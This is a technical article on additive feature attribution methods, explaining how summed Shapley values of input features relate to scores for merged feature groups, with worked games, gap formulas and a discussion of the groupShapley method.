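# Adding up feature attributions: from model inputs to units people can read

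## What an additive attribution is, and four things a group's score can mean

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of inputs, such as the floor area, age and location of a flat, and returns a number, such as an estimated price. An attribution method gives each input a score for how much it contributed to that number. A bank can use these scores to tell a rejected applicant what counted against them, and a biologist can use them to rank genes for further testing.

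A contribution only makes sense relative to a baseline, which is either the model's output on one chosen reference input or its average output over a dataset. If a model prices a flat at 340,000 and its average price is 300,000, the difference to explain is 40,000. A method is additive when its scores for all the input features add up to exactly that difference.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the widely used SHAP method, wrote all additive methods in one form:

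g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here φ₀ is the baseline, φᵢ is the score of input i, and zᵢ is 1 when input i is present and 0 when it is missing. With every z set to 1, g has to equal the model's actual output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Game theorists call it efficiency, and writers on gradient-based methods call it completeness. (Integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, has the property too.)

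With hundreds of inputs, individual scores are hard to read. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) suggests sorting the inputs of a house-price model into groups such as house attributes (number of rooms, building year) and locality (distance to the nearest shop or gym), and giving each group one score. The quickest way to get that score is to sum the members' scores. The full set of scores adds up to something meaningful, but the meaning of a group's sum is less obvious and depends on how each score was computed.

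### The Shapley value

The most studied additive scores are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for cooperative games, where the problem is to divide what all the players earn together, given what every possible coalition of them would earn. In a model, the players are the units that receive scores, such as columns of a table or words of a text. A value function v replaces the earnings. For any set of units S, v(S) is the model's output when only the units in S are present.

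To score unit i, start with no units at all and add them one at a time in some order. When i's turn comes, record how much v changes. Do this for every possible order and average the changes. With n units in the full set N, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, is the probability that exactly the units in S come before i in a random order.

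Within any single order, the changes take the output from v(∅), with nothing present, to v(N), with everything present, so they add up to v(N) − v(∅). Averaging each feature's changes over orders preserves this total, so the attributions satisfy efficiency.

Efficiency is one of four properties, and Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that has all four. Symmetry requires that two units with the same effect on every coalition get the same score. The null-player property gives a score of zero to a unit that never changes v. Linearity says that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Linearity is why, for instance, scores against many baselines can be averaged, a result that *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) derives for SHAP.

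### What it means for an input to be missing

Unlike a cooperative game, a model doesn't come with a value function. Most models need a number in every input slot, so somebody has to decide what to put in the slot of a missing unit, and the scores depend on that decision.

The simplest choice is a fixed reference value for each input. For three inputs, Herren and colleagues list the eight hybrid inputs this produces, ranging from all reference values to all actual values, and v is the model's output on each. The scores depend heavily on the reference, even when the model and its output stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. If the reference is (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, only the second input changes, so it gets the whole 1.

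More often the analyst averages over data, and here two value functions are in common use:

- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The missing inputs take the values they tend to have given the known ones.
- Marginal, or interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The missing inputs come from the data without regard to the known ones, though they keep their usual relations to each other.

Suppose a flat's floor area is known to be 200 square metres but its number of rooms is missing. The conditional version fills in room counts typical of very large flats. The marginal version draws room counts from the whole dataset, so some of its made-up flats have 200 square metres and a single room.

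*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of the difference. Its model is f = x₁, which ignores the second input, x₂. In the data, both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal to each other. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves ½ to divide between the inputs. Under the marginal version, learning x₂ doesn't change the expected output, so x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0. Under the conditional version, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so v({2}) is already 1. Each input then gets ¼, even though the model never uses x₂.

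*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) traces the word "interventional" to a reading in which the intervention is on the algorithm's inputs, not on anything in the outside world. Under that reading, setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the interventional average is the same as the marginal one.

Researchers have long disagreed about which version is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then approximated it with the marginal one under the simplifying assumption that the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal version is the correct definition, since the aim is to explain what the algorithm does with its inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) found serious problems with both, because the conditional version requires an additional model of how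 the inputs relate and the marginal version evaluates the model on inputs unlike those it normally receives.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application, and they support each with an experiment. In the first, they fitted a logistic regression to peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's inputs by score, and set up to ten of the top inputs to their average values. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted odds of default far more than the conditional one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because an input's marginal score in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change produced by setting it to the average. In the second experiment, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug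 response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a Lasso model, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spreads credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. So "true to the model" and "true to the data" seem to be different goals, which a better estimator probably could not reconcile.

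Any claim about what a group contributes is about one particular v, so v has to be chosen before groups are scored.

### Interaction terms and the equal split

With v fixed, it breaks up into pieces that belong to particular sets of units. Measure v from the baseline, so that v(∅) = 0. The piece for a single unit is its value alone. The piece for a pair is whatever the pair produces beyond its two members taken separately:

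Δ({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2})

For a larger set S, Δ(S) is v(S) minus the pieces of all the smaller sets inside S. Game theorists call these pieces Harsanyi dividends. We call them interaction terms, including the pieces for single units. An interaction term contributes to the output only when every unit in its set is present, so v(S) is the sum of the terms for all sets inside S, including S itself.

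The Shapley value splits each term equally among its members. To see why, consider the term of a set with three members and add the units in a random order. The term appears at the moment when the last of its three members joins, and the Shapley recipe counts the whole of it towards that last member. Each of the three is equally likely to come last. On average, then, each gets a third. In symbols:

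φᵢ = Σ Δ(T) / |T|, over all sets T that contain i

*InstaSHAP* (2025) likewise describes the value of each interaction as "uniformly divided" among its constituents. Shapley's four properties also imply this equal split. In a game whose value is 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise, the null-player property gives units outside T a score of 0, and symmetry and efficiency together give each member of T a score of 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity extends the equal split to each term in the sum.

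Interaction terms belong to v, and they can appear even when the model contains no interaction. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the conditional version gives each input a value of ½ alone and both together a value of ½, so the pair's term is ½ − ½ − ½ = −½. This term is negative because the two inputs carry the same information. A closely related decomposition in statistics, functional ANOVA, breaks a function into separate effects of inputs and combinations of inputs. Herren and colleagues point out that the terms have that interpretation when the inputs are independent. The equal split holds whether or not the inputs are independent.

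A small game makes all of this concrete. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, use one with three units and these values:

| Units present | Interaction term Δ | Value v |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 3 | 3 |
| {3} | 5 | 5 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 5 |
| {1,3} | 2 | 9 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 10 |
| {1,2,3} | 3 | 17 |

The value of {1,3}, for instance, is 2 + 5 + 2 = 9. With all three units present every term counts, and the total is 17. The Shapley values follow from the equal split:

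- Unit 1: 2 + 2/2 + 3/3 = 4
- Unit 2: 3 + 2/2 + 3/3 = 5
- Unit 3: 5 + 2/2 + 2/2 + 3/3 = 8

They add up to 17, as efficiency requires.

### What is the pair {1,2} worth?

Suppose a reader regards units 1 and 2 as two halves of one thing and wants a single number for it. At least four numbers are reasonable, and in this game they all differ.

**The solo effect is 5.** With only the pair present, the output rises from 0 to v({1,2}) = 5. This is the relevant score for someone who wants to know how much the pair changes the output without unit 3.

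**The removal effect is 12.** This is how much the output drops when the pair is removed and everything else stays in place. Only unit 3 remains, so the output falls from 17 to v({3}) = 5. The removal effect exceeds the solo effect by 7, the total of the three interaction terms that join the pair to unit 3 (2 + 2 + 3). The solo effect excludes these terms because unit 3 is absent, while the removal effect includes them because they disappear with the pair.

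**The merged-group value is 8.5.** To get it, we treat units 1 and 2 as a single block, present or absent together, and compute an ordinary Shapley value. With two players, there are two orders. The block adds 5 if it goes first and 12 if it goes second, which averages to 8.5. This value measures what the pair contributes as one unit, averaged over how much of the rest is already there. It is exactly halfway between the solo and removal effects only because there is a single other unit. With more, the average would also include cases where only some of the other units are present.

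**The summed score is 9.** Add the two Shapley values, 4 + 5. Here units 1 and 2 remain separate players, and the sum is the credit that the two collect between them when each joins at its own random moment. The six possible orders show where the number comes from:

| Order | Unit 1 adds | Unit 2 adds | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
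| 2, 3, 1 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 9 |

In four of the orders, the pair's two units join consecutively, and their combined contribution is either the solo effect or the removal effect. In the other two, unit 3 joins between them. Those two orders can't occur when the pair is treated as a block, and including them raises the average from 8.5 to 9.

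The same four numbers look tidier as shares of the interaction terms:

| Term | Size | Solo | Merged | Summed | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {3} | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {1,2,3} | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 12 |

All four scores include the 5 that the pair produces internally, but they include different amounts of the 7 that it produces jointly with unit 3. The solo effect includes none of it, the removal effect includes all of it, and the merged value and the sum each include part of it. The merged value and the sum differ by half a point solely because of the last term, the only one that involves both members of the pair and an outsider. The pair receives half of that term when it is merged into one block, and two thirds when its members are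 counted separately.

Kępczyński and Skibski list the 5 and the 9 in their table for this game. The 8.5 follows from their formula for merged groups, and the 12 comes from a subtraction. They also propose a group score beyond these four, the Union Shapley value, which is 8 for this pair. It is a weighted sum of removal effects over all coalitions, so it differs from the removal effect from the full set.

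The choice can change the ranking of groups as well as their scores, as another of Kępczyński and Skibski's examples shows. Players A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and no other cooperation exists. Each player has a Shapley value of ½, so the pairs {A,B} and {A,C} both have a summed score of 1. Their merged-group values are also both 1. But {A,B} alone produces 1, while {A,C} alone produces nothing. Removing {A,B} reduces total output by 1, and removing {A,C} reduces it by 2 because it breaks both partnerships. So {A,B} ranks higher when pairs are judged by what they produce alone, and {A,C} ranks higher when they are judged by how much output is lost without them.

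The additive form that Lundberg and Lee gave can also mislead. In the three-unit game their explanation model is g(z) = 4z₁ + 5z₂ + 8z₃. Setting z₁ and z₂ to 1 and z₃ to 0 gives 9, which looks like a prediction of the output with only units 1 and 2 present, but the actual output is 5. Efficiency ensures that g matches v when all units are present, and the baseline term ensures that it matches when none are, but g need not match v in between. In this game g is too high for all six intermediate sets, by 2 to 4 points.

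Efficiency doesn't help to choose among the four scores either. Jullum and colleagues point out that Shapley values computed directly for whole groups satisfy efficiency, just as the individual values do, and that they generally differ from the sums of those individual values. In the three-unit game, merging the pair also changes unit 3's score from 8 to 8.5, so the merged split is 8.5 + 8.5 and the summed split is 9 + 8. Both add up to 17. The solo and removal effects also add up to 17 if the pair is credited with one and unit 3 with the other, giving 5 + 12 if the pair goes first and 12 + 5 if it goes last. Checking that the scores add up to 17 therefore doesn't tell an analyst whether 9 is a fair estimate of what the pair does alone, or of how much the total would fall without it. Here it is 4 too high for the first and 3 too low for the second.

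## When adding Shapley values gives the value of the group

In the three-unit game, a single interaction term made the sum of the pair's Shapley values half a point higher than the pair's value as a merged group. The same calculation gives an exact formula for this gap for any group in any game, and for many groups the gap is zero.

### The gap from a single interaction term

The Shapley value splits an interaction term Δ(T) equally among the t units in the set T. If q of those units belong to the group, their Shapley values together include q/t of the term.

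When the group is merged into one block, the term still needs all t units, but q of them now arrive together. The term therefore depends on t − q + 1 players, the t − q outside units and the block, and the block gets 1/(t − q + 1) of the term. In *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, a later version of their paper on the Union Shapley value, Kępczyński and Skibski (2026) derive the block's share more formally, by adding up its contributions to every coalition of outsiders.

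Subtracting one share from the other gives the gap:

summed − merged = Δ(T) · [ q/t − 1/(t − q + 1) ] = Δ(T) · (q − 1)(t − q) / [ t(t − q + 1) ]

The gap for the whole group is the sum of this expression over all interaction terms. In the three-unit game, the term on {1,2,3} has size 3, with t = 3 and q = 2. The fraction is (1 × 1)/(3 × 2) = 1/6, so this term contributes 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. Every other term contributes 0, so the gap is 0.5.

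The fraction is zero in two cases. If only one member of the group takes part in a term (q = 1), that member's share is 1/t whether or not it belongs to a block. If the term lies wholly inside the group (q = t), the group gets all of it either way. So a gap occurs only if a term contains at least two members of the group and at least one outsider, which means at least three units. If v has only single effects and pairwise terms, the Shapley values of any group's members add up to the group's value.

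Boosted trees of depth two are a practical case where adding works. Each path through such a tree tests at most two inputs, so the model is a sum of functions of at most two inputs each. With fixed reference values or the marginal value function, v then has no terms on three or more units, so the Shapley values over any set of columns add up to exactly the value of the group. With deeper trees, the sum may differ from that value.

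When a gap does exist, its size depends on how the term's units divide between the group and the rest:

| Units in the term (t) | Units in the group (q) | Share in the sum | Share when merged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 9 | 9/10 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 100 | 90 | 9/10 | 1/11 | about 0.81 |

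The merged share depends only on the number of outsiders, t − q, while the summed share also depends on how many inputs the group is split into. Suppose an interaction needs two inputs, A and B, and each gets half the credit. If A is stored as nine columns instead, all of which the interaction needs, those columns together get nine tenths of the credit and B gets one tenth, even though the model computes the same thing as before. Merging the nine columns restores the even split.

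The fraction is never negative, so the direction of the gap depends on the sign of the term. Positive terms, where units together contribute more than their smaller combinations account for, raise the sum above the merged value, and negative terms lower it below. When a group is involved in terms of both signs, their gaps partly cancel. A small gap at one input is therefore weak evidence that the group has no such interactions with the rest of the model.

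### Grouping the other units as well

The formula above merges one group and leaves every other unit unchanged. Sorting all the inputs into groups, as groupShapley does, also changes the number of units outside any given group. Jullum and colleagues note that earlier game-theoretic work compared one merged group with individual players, while their method compares groups with groups.

With every unit in some group, each interaction term splits equally among the groups it touches. If it touches k groups, each gets 1/k, and the gap for a group with q units in the term becomes

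Δ(T) · ( q/t − 1/k )

Whether the Shapley values of a group's units add up to the Shapley value of the merged group can depend on how the other units are grouped. Suppose there are four units in two groups, {1,2} and {3,4}, and the only nonzero term is an interaction worth 12 among all four units. Each unit has a Shapley value of 3, so the sum for {1,2} is 6. If the analyst merges {1,2} but leaves units 3 and 4 separate, there are three players and {1,2} gets 4. If the analyst also merges {3,4}, there are two players and {1,2} gets 6, which equals the sum.

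Merging other units can also make a group's value differ from the sum of its members' Shapley values. Suppose the term worth 12 involves only units 1, 3 and 4. Each of them gets 4 and unit 2 gets 0, so the scores in {1,2} sum to 4. Merging only {1,2} leaves its value at 4, because unit 2 isn't in the term. But if {3,4} is also merged, the term is split equally between two blocks, and {1,2} gets 6.

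When all units are in groups, a term causes no gap exactly when it includes the same number of units from every group it touches. A term on two units always passes, since the units are either in the same group or in one group each. A term on three units passes if they are all in one group or in three different groups, and fails if two are in one group and the third is in another. Both sets of scores add up to the same total, so whatever one group gains from summing, the other groups lose.

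### Copied inputs

Even in a model with no interactions, the sum of the Shapley values can differ from the value of the group if the inputs depend on each other. For example, a model might return its third input, f = x₃, on data where x₁ and x₂ are exact copies of x₃. We scale the output so that it exceeds the baseline by 1.

Under the conditional value function, knowing any one of the three inputs reveals the other two, so v is 1 for every set except the empty one. The three inputs are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the values for the group {1,2} sum to 2/3. If the group is instead merged into a single player, the only other player is x₃, which carries the same information, so the merged group and x₃ each have a value of 1/2.

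The interaction terms account for the difference between the summed score of 2/3 and the merged value of 1/2. Each input alone has a term of 1, each pair has a term of −1 to correct for the duplication, and all three together have a term of +1. Only the three-way term can cause a gap, and the gap is a sixth of that term, or 1/6. The gap grows with more copies. Nine copies of x₃ have scores that sum to 9/10, while their merged value stays at 1/2.

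The problem disappears under the marginal value function, because inputs that the model ignores get 0, and so does their group, whether we add the inputs' scores or score the group as a single input. Whether a group's scores add up to its value therefore depends on the choice of v as well as on the model.

A product of three inputs gives the same two scores for a different reason. Let f = x₁·x₂·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a reference of 0 for each. No input has any effect unless all three are present, so the only term is +1 on the full set. The pair {1,2} has a summed score of 2/3 and a merged value of 1/2, but its solo effect is 0 and its removal effect is 1. With the copies, the pair alone produces the full output, and removing it changes nothing because x₃ remains. Neither the sum nor the merged value shows whether a group duplicates the other inputs or is needed for them to have any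 effect.

Dependence between inputs can also make the sum wrong when the model has an interaction that would be harmless by itself. Let x₂ be a copy of x₁, and let the model multiply x₁ by an independent third input, with all inputs averaging zero. At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. Under the conditional version, v is 1 when the third input and at least one of the copies are present, and 0 otherwise. The two copies' scores add up to 1/3, but their merged value is 1/2. The sum is too low because the term on all three inputs is −1.

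### Two conditions that guarantee agreement

Jullum and colleagues proved that the summed scores and the directly computed group scores agree under two conditions:

- Additive separability: the model is a sum of functions, one per group, and each function uses only the inputs of its own group.
- Group independence: the inputs in one group are statistically independent of the inputs in every other group. Inputs within a group may depend on each other in any way.

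The proof uses the conditional value function, v. Separability means the model splits into one piece per group, and independence means that knowing one group's inputs doesn't change the expected value of the other groups' pieces. So v also splits into one part per group, and how much an input changes v depends only on which members of its own group are already present. Every interaction term therefore involves inputs from only one group, and both methods give that group the whole term.

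The theorem also gives the common value, which is the group's piece of the model at the actual input minus the average of that piece. Under these conditions, the solo effect (what the group adds on its own), the removal effect (what the output loses without it), the merged-group value and the summed score all equal this value. A companion theorem shows that the Shapley value of one input can be computed by considering only the other inputs in its group. With 50 inputs in groups of 10, each score then needs 2⁹ = 512 terms instead of 2⁴⁹.

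With the marginal value function, separability is sufficient even if the groups are strongly dependent, because fixing the values of one group never changes the average of another group's piece.

Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that real applications rarely meet both conditions, but stress that the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. By the gap formula, if all the inputs are independent, a model can multiply pairs of inputs from different groups, which breaks separability, and the two methods will still agree exactly. The methods can disagree only if there are terms on three or more units that divide unevenly between groups, and even those terms can cancel.

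### What the simulations found

To see what happens when the conditions fail, Jullum and colleagues drew ten inputs from a multivariate normal distribution. Every pair of inputs had the same correlation, which they set in turn to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. They tested two groupings, one with three groups of four, four and two inputs, and one with five groups of two. At each of 100 test points, they computed every group's score by both methods, using the conditional value function, and averaged the absolute difference over the groups. They scaled all the models to a standard deviation of 1 to make the differences comparable.

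Three of their models were built on a linear function and three on a sum of cosines. In each set of three, one model had no interactions, one had interactions only within groups, and one had interactions only across groups. The interactions in the linear models were simple products such as x₁·x₅. The cosine models used a more complicated function of two inputs, h(a, b) = ab + ab² + ba².

The linear results fit the formula well. Products of inputs from different groups did not increase the difference, as expected for terms that involve only two inputs. Correlation did increase it, even in the model without interactions.

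A small calculation shows why weak correlations cause only a small gap. Suppose a model returns one input, x₄, and the analyst knows some of three others, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with a value of 1. If all four have standard normal distributions with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the expected output with s of the three known is sρ / (1 + (s − 1)ρ). Each additional known input adds less to the expected output than the one before. Interactions need at least three inputs to cause a gap, and the interaction term on {1,2,3} computed from these expectations is about 0.005 at a correlation of 0.1, 0.08 at 0.3, 0.50 at 0.7 and 0.82 at 0.9. At a correlation of 1 it reaches 1, as it did for the exact copies.

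The differences were larger and more spread out with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that having more inputs per group adds variance to the summed scores, but uneven group sizes may be a better explanation. If all ten inputs were exact copies of one another, each would have a Shapley value of 1/10. Five groups of two would then get 1/5 each, whether we summed the inputs' values or treated each group as a single block. Groups of four, four and two would have summed scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 but would get 1/3 each as blocks, an average difference of about 0.09. At a correlation of 0.9, the simulated inputs were close enough to exact copies for the same effect to appear.

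In a further experiment, Jullum and colleagues fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups from 0 to 0.9, using the models with interactions inside groups only. The two methods nearly agreed when the correlation between groups was small, despite the strong correlation within them. Any increase in the correlation between groups widened the difference for the uneven groups, but only a strong correlation did so for the five pairs. This is a practical reason to put correlated inputs in the same group, because the interaction terms that their shared information creates then stay inside that group.

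Jullum and colleagues report one result that conflicts with the formula. For the cosine model with interactions across groups, they report a large difference between the two methods even when the correlation is zero, and it does not grow further as the correlation rises. They conclude that non-additive models often make the two methods differ. But this model's interactions, though non-linear, involve only two inputs each, and all the inputs are independent at zero correlation, so the difference should be exactly zero.

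We can check the formula on one of these interactions, h(x₁, x₅), at x₁ = 1 and x₅ = 2, where h = 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. Each input has mean 0 and mean square 1, so the expected value of h is 0 with neither input known, 1 with only x₁ known, and 2 with only x₅ known. The pair's interaction term is 8 − 1 − 2 = 5, and half of it goes to each input, so x₁ gets 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and x₅ gets 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. When we score the groups instead, the group with x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 8 − 2 = 6 if it comes second, for an average of 3.5. The group with x₅ gets 4.5. The methods agree for this interaction, and by linearity they agree for any sum of such interactions.

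*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) describes the same cancellation for Shapley scores that measure a group's effect on a model's predictive performance. Single effects, interactions inside the group and two-way interactions across groups cancel in the difference between the group's score and the sum of its features' scores. Only higher-order interactions across groups remain.

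Sampling error is a possible cause of the discrepancy. Jullum and colleagues estimated each conditional expectation from 1,000 random draws, and they note that this keeps the measured difference above zero even where their theorem guarantees agreement. The function h contains cubic terms, whose averages can be noisy when an input is far from zero. But there are reasons to doubt this explanation. The cosine model with interactions inside groups uses the same h and the same number of draws, yet it showed no comparable jump. And since the models have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in an average of 1,000 draws should be about 0.03 or less. A much larger difference would suggest another cause, perhaps a mistake in the code. Repeating the calculation with 100,000 draws would help test this, because sampling error should shrink about tenfold. Until someone does this, the result is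 poor evidence that non-linear interactions between pairs of inputs prevent Shapley values from adding up.

### What game theorists know about merging

Game theorists met this gap decades before anyone applied Shapley values to models, when they asked whether players gain or lose by acting as one. In *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*, Besner (2021) recounts an observation by John Harsanyi, the economist after whom the dividends are named, that players in simple bargaining weaken their position against the rest when they unite into one unit. This became known as the Harsanyi paradox.

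In the simplest case, players earn nothing unless they all agree, so the only interaction term is the one on all the players. Three players with 12 to divide get 4 each. If two of them merge, they get 6 together instead of 8. One explanation, which Besner attributes to Chae and Heidhues, is that players who merge trade several "rights to talk" for one. This description also fits a model's inputs, since summing scores in effect gives a group one vote per column.

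The paradox doesn't arise when two players are what Besner calls disjointly productive, meaning that neither one's contribution to any coalition depends on whether the other is already in it. Equivalently, no interaction term contains them both. Two such players can merge without changing their combined Shapley value or anyone else's, and so can a larger group if every pair in it meets the condition. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the values still add up when members of the group interact with each other, as long as no outsider is in the same interaction term.

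Merging can also help the players who merge. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) gives one example where it hurts them and one where it helps. In the first, there are three players. A coalition of one or two earns one unit per player, and all three together earn a, which is more than 3. Each player has a Shapley value of a/3, so two have 2a/3 in total, but after merging they get only (a + 1)/2. They lose (a − 3)/6, which is a sixth of the positive three-way interaction term. In the second, coalitions of one, two, three and four players earn 1, 3, 6 and 9. Each of the four players has a Shapley value of 9/4, so two have 4.5 in total, and after merging they get 14/3, or about 4.67. They gain because the four-way interaction term is −1. In both games a player's contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows, so that property doesn't determine whether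 merging helps.

The best-known alternative to the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, averages a unit's contribution over all coalitions of the other units, weighting every coalition equally. An interaction term on t units appears in one member's contribution only if the other t − 1 members are already present. A random coalition includes each of those members with probability 1/2, so every unit in the term gets 1/2^(t−1) of it.

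Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, studied what happens to this value when two players merge. The two players' Banzhaf values always add up to the merged player's Banzhaf value, a property called 2-efficiency. If both players are in a term with t players, together they get 2/2^(t−1) = 1/2^(t−2) of it. The merged player gets the same share, because merging leaves t − 1 players in the term. In the three-unit game, the Banzhaf values of units 1, 2 and 3 are 3.75, 4.75 and 7.75. The values of units 1 and 2 add up to 8.5, which is the value of the merged group. Their Shapley values did not add up to this number.

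The agreement doesn't extend beyond merging two units. If three members of a term merge, their scores add up to 3/2^(t−1) of the term, while the merged player gets 4/2^(t−1). For a term on just those three units, the sum is 3/4 of the term and the merged player gets all of it. Merging in two steps gives the same mismatch. When units 1 and 2 merge, the merged player gets the sum of their scores, but unit 3's score rises from 1/4 to 1/2 before it joins them. If ten members merge, their scores add up to 10/2^(t−1) of the term, while the merged player gets 512/2^(t−1). The Banzhaf value also lacks efficiency. In the three-unit game, its scores total 16.25, not 17.

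*Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus and Takeng, 2024) restates Lehrer's theorem that the Banzhaf value is the only rule that satisfies 2-efficiency, meaning that a merged pair gets the sum of its members' values, and also splits two-player games in the standard way, giving each player its solo value plus half of the interaction. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) proves that the standard split can be replaced by the requirement that a player who always adds the same amount gets exactly that amount. Shapley values meet both of these requirements but differ from the Banzhaf value, so they cannot satisfy 2-efficiency. Casajus notes that they do preserve the total when all the players merge into one. Since the Banzhaf value is not efficient, no rule can be efficient, split two-player games in the standard way and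 add up correctly for every merged pair.

Knudsen and Østerdal proved the even broader result that no rule can preserve the sum under every merger if it divides the full output and ignores the players' names. Their proof uses only a few small games.

Let units 1 and 2 earn 1 each alone and unit 3 earn 2. The pair {1,2} earns 4, the other two pairs earn 3 each, and all three units together earn 6. Merging units 1 and 2 into a block leaves a two-player game in which the block earns 4 alone, unit 3 earns 2 alone, and together they earn 6. Merging two of three identical units that earn 2 each and gain nothing by cooperating leaves the same two-player game. Each identical unit must get 2, so the block must get 4. In the original game, units 1 and 2 must therefore share 4, leaving 2 for unit 3. Since units 1 and 2 are interchangeable, every unit gets 2.

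Merging units 2 and 3 instead gives a block that earns 3 alone. Unit 1 earns 1 alone, and together they earn 6. The same game results from merging three of four identical units, where coalitions of one, two, three and four units earn 1, 2, 3 and 6 respectively. Each of the four must get 1.5, so the block must get 4.5. But units 2 and 3 get only 4 between them, which is a contradiction.

An analyst therefore can't remove the gap in general by replacing Shapley values with another set of scores that add up to the output, but can instead look for particular games and groups where merging does no harm. Derks and Tijs (2000), in *On merge properties of the Shapley value*, did this for players who merge according to a partition, which corresponds to putting all of a model's inputs into groups. They asked what conditions on the game and the partition make merging beneficial under the Shapley value,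 and reported two suitable classes of games from telecommunication problems.

Under the partition formula, merging increases a group's share of a positive term when the group has fewer units in the term than the average of the groups involved, and decreases it when the group has more. For example, suppose a positive interaction needs all ten columns of one group and both columns of another. Adding up Shapley values gives the larger group five sixths of the interaction, while scoring the two groups directly gives each half.

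## Computing a value for the group directly

An analyst can compute the merged-group value without scoring the members first. This usually takes much less computation, because the time needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of players, and there are fewer groups than inputs.

### Groups as players

groupShapley, the method that Jullum and colleagues proposed, applies the ordinary Shapley formula to groups. It therefore needs v only for unions of whole groups. With M separate inputs, each Shapley value is a sum over 2^(M−1) sets of other players. With G groups, the number falls to 2^(G−1). For 50 inputs in five groups, that is a reduction by a factor of 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

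Jullum and colleagues demonstrate the method on a public car-insurance dataset with 10,302 records. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to predict whether a customer had made a claim, and its average predicted probability was 27.3%. They give the number of inputs as 23, although the ones they list come to 21, and sort them into three groups:

- Personal information (P): age, income, education, job, children, distance to work and so on.
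- Track record (T): past claims, penalty points, a revoked licence, time as a customer.
- Car information (C): the car's value, age and type, and whether it is red.

With 23 separate players, a single Shapley value has 2²², or about 4.2 million, terms. With three groups it has four, and the score for personal information is

φ_P = ⅓[v(P) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(P,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(P,C) − v(C)] + ⅓[v(P,T,C) − v(T,C)]

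Here v(∅) is the average prediction and v(P,T,C) is the customer's own prediction, so only six conditional averages remain to estimate for each customer.

Jullum and colleagues explain four predictions this way. For a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work, personal information raised the predicted risk most. For a 37-year-old father with ten penalty points and a revoked licence, track record raised it most. A 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims had a negative score for personal information and positive scores for the other two groups. A 50-year-old woman with a minivan and no claims had negative scores for all three groups.

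These results are plausible, but they show how much detail the grouping removes. Jullum and colleagues explain the mother's high score by her long commute and her two children who drive, but a single score for 13 inputs can't confirm that. The woman with the minivan commutes even farther, 42 miles, yet her personal information lowered the prediction. To find out what the commute contributed, an analyst would have to score it separately.

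They see no reason to prefer summed scores, which take longer to compute and are not in general the Shapley values of the game between groups. They are right about computing time, but the second objection assumes that the groups are the correct players, which depends on what the analyst wants to know. Sums are also more flexible once the individual scores have been computed, because any new grouping needs only addition. With groupShapley, merging two existing groups requires no further model evaluations, since v is already available for every union of groups, but splitting a group does.

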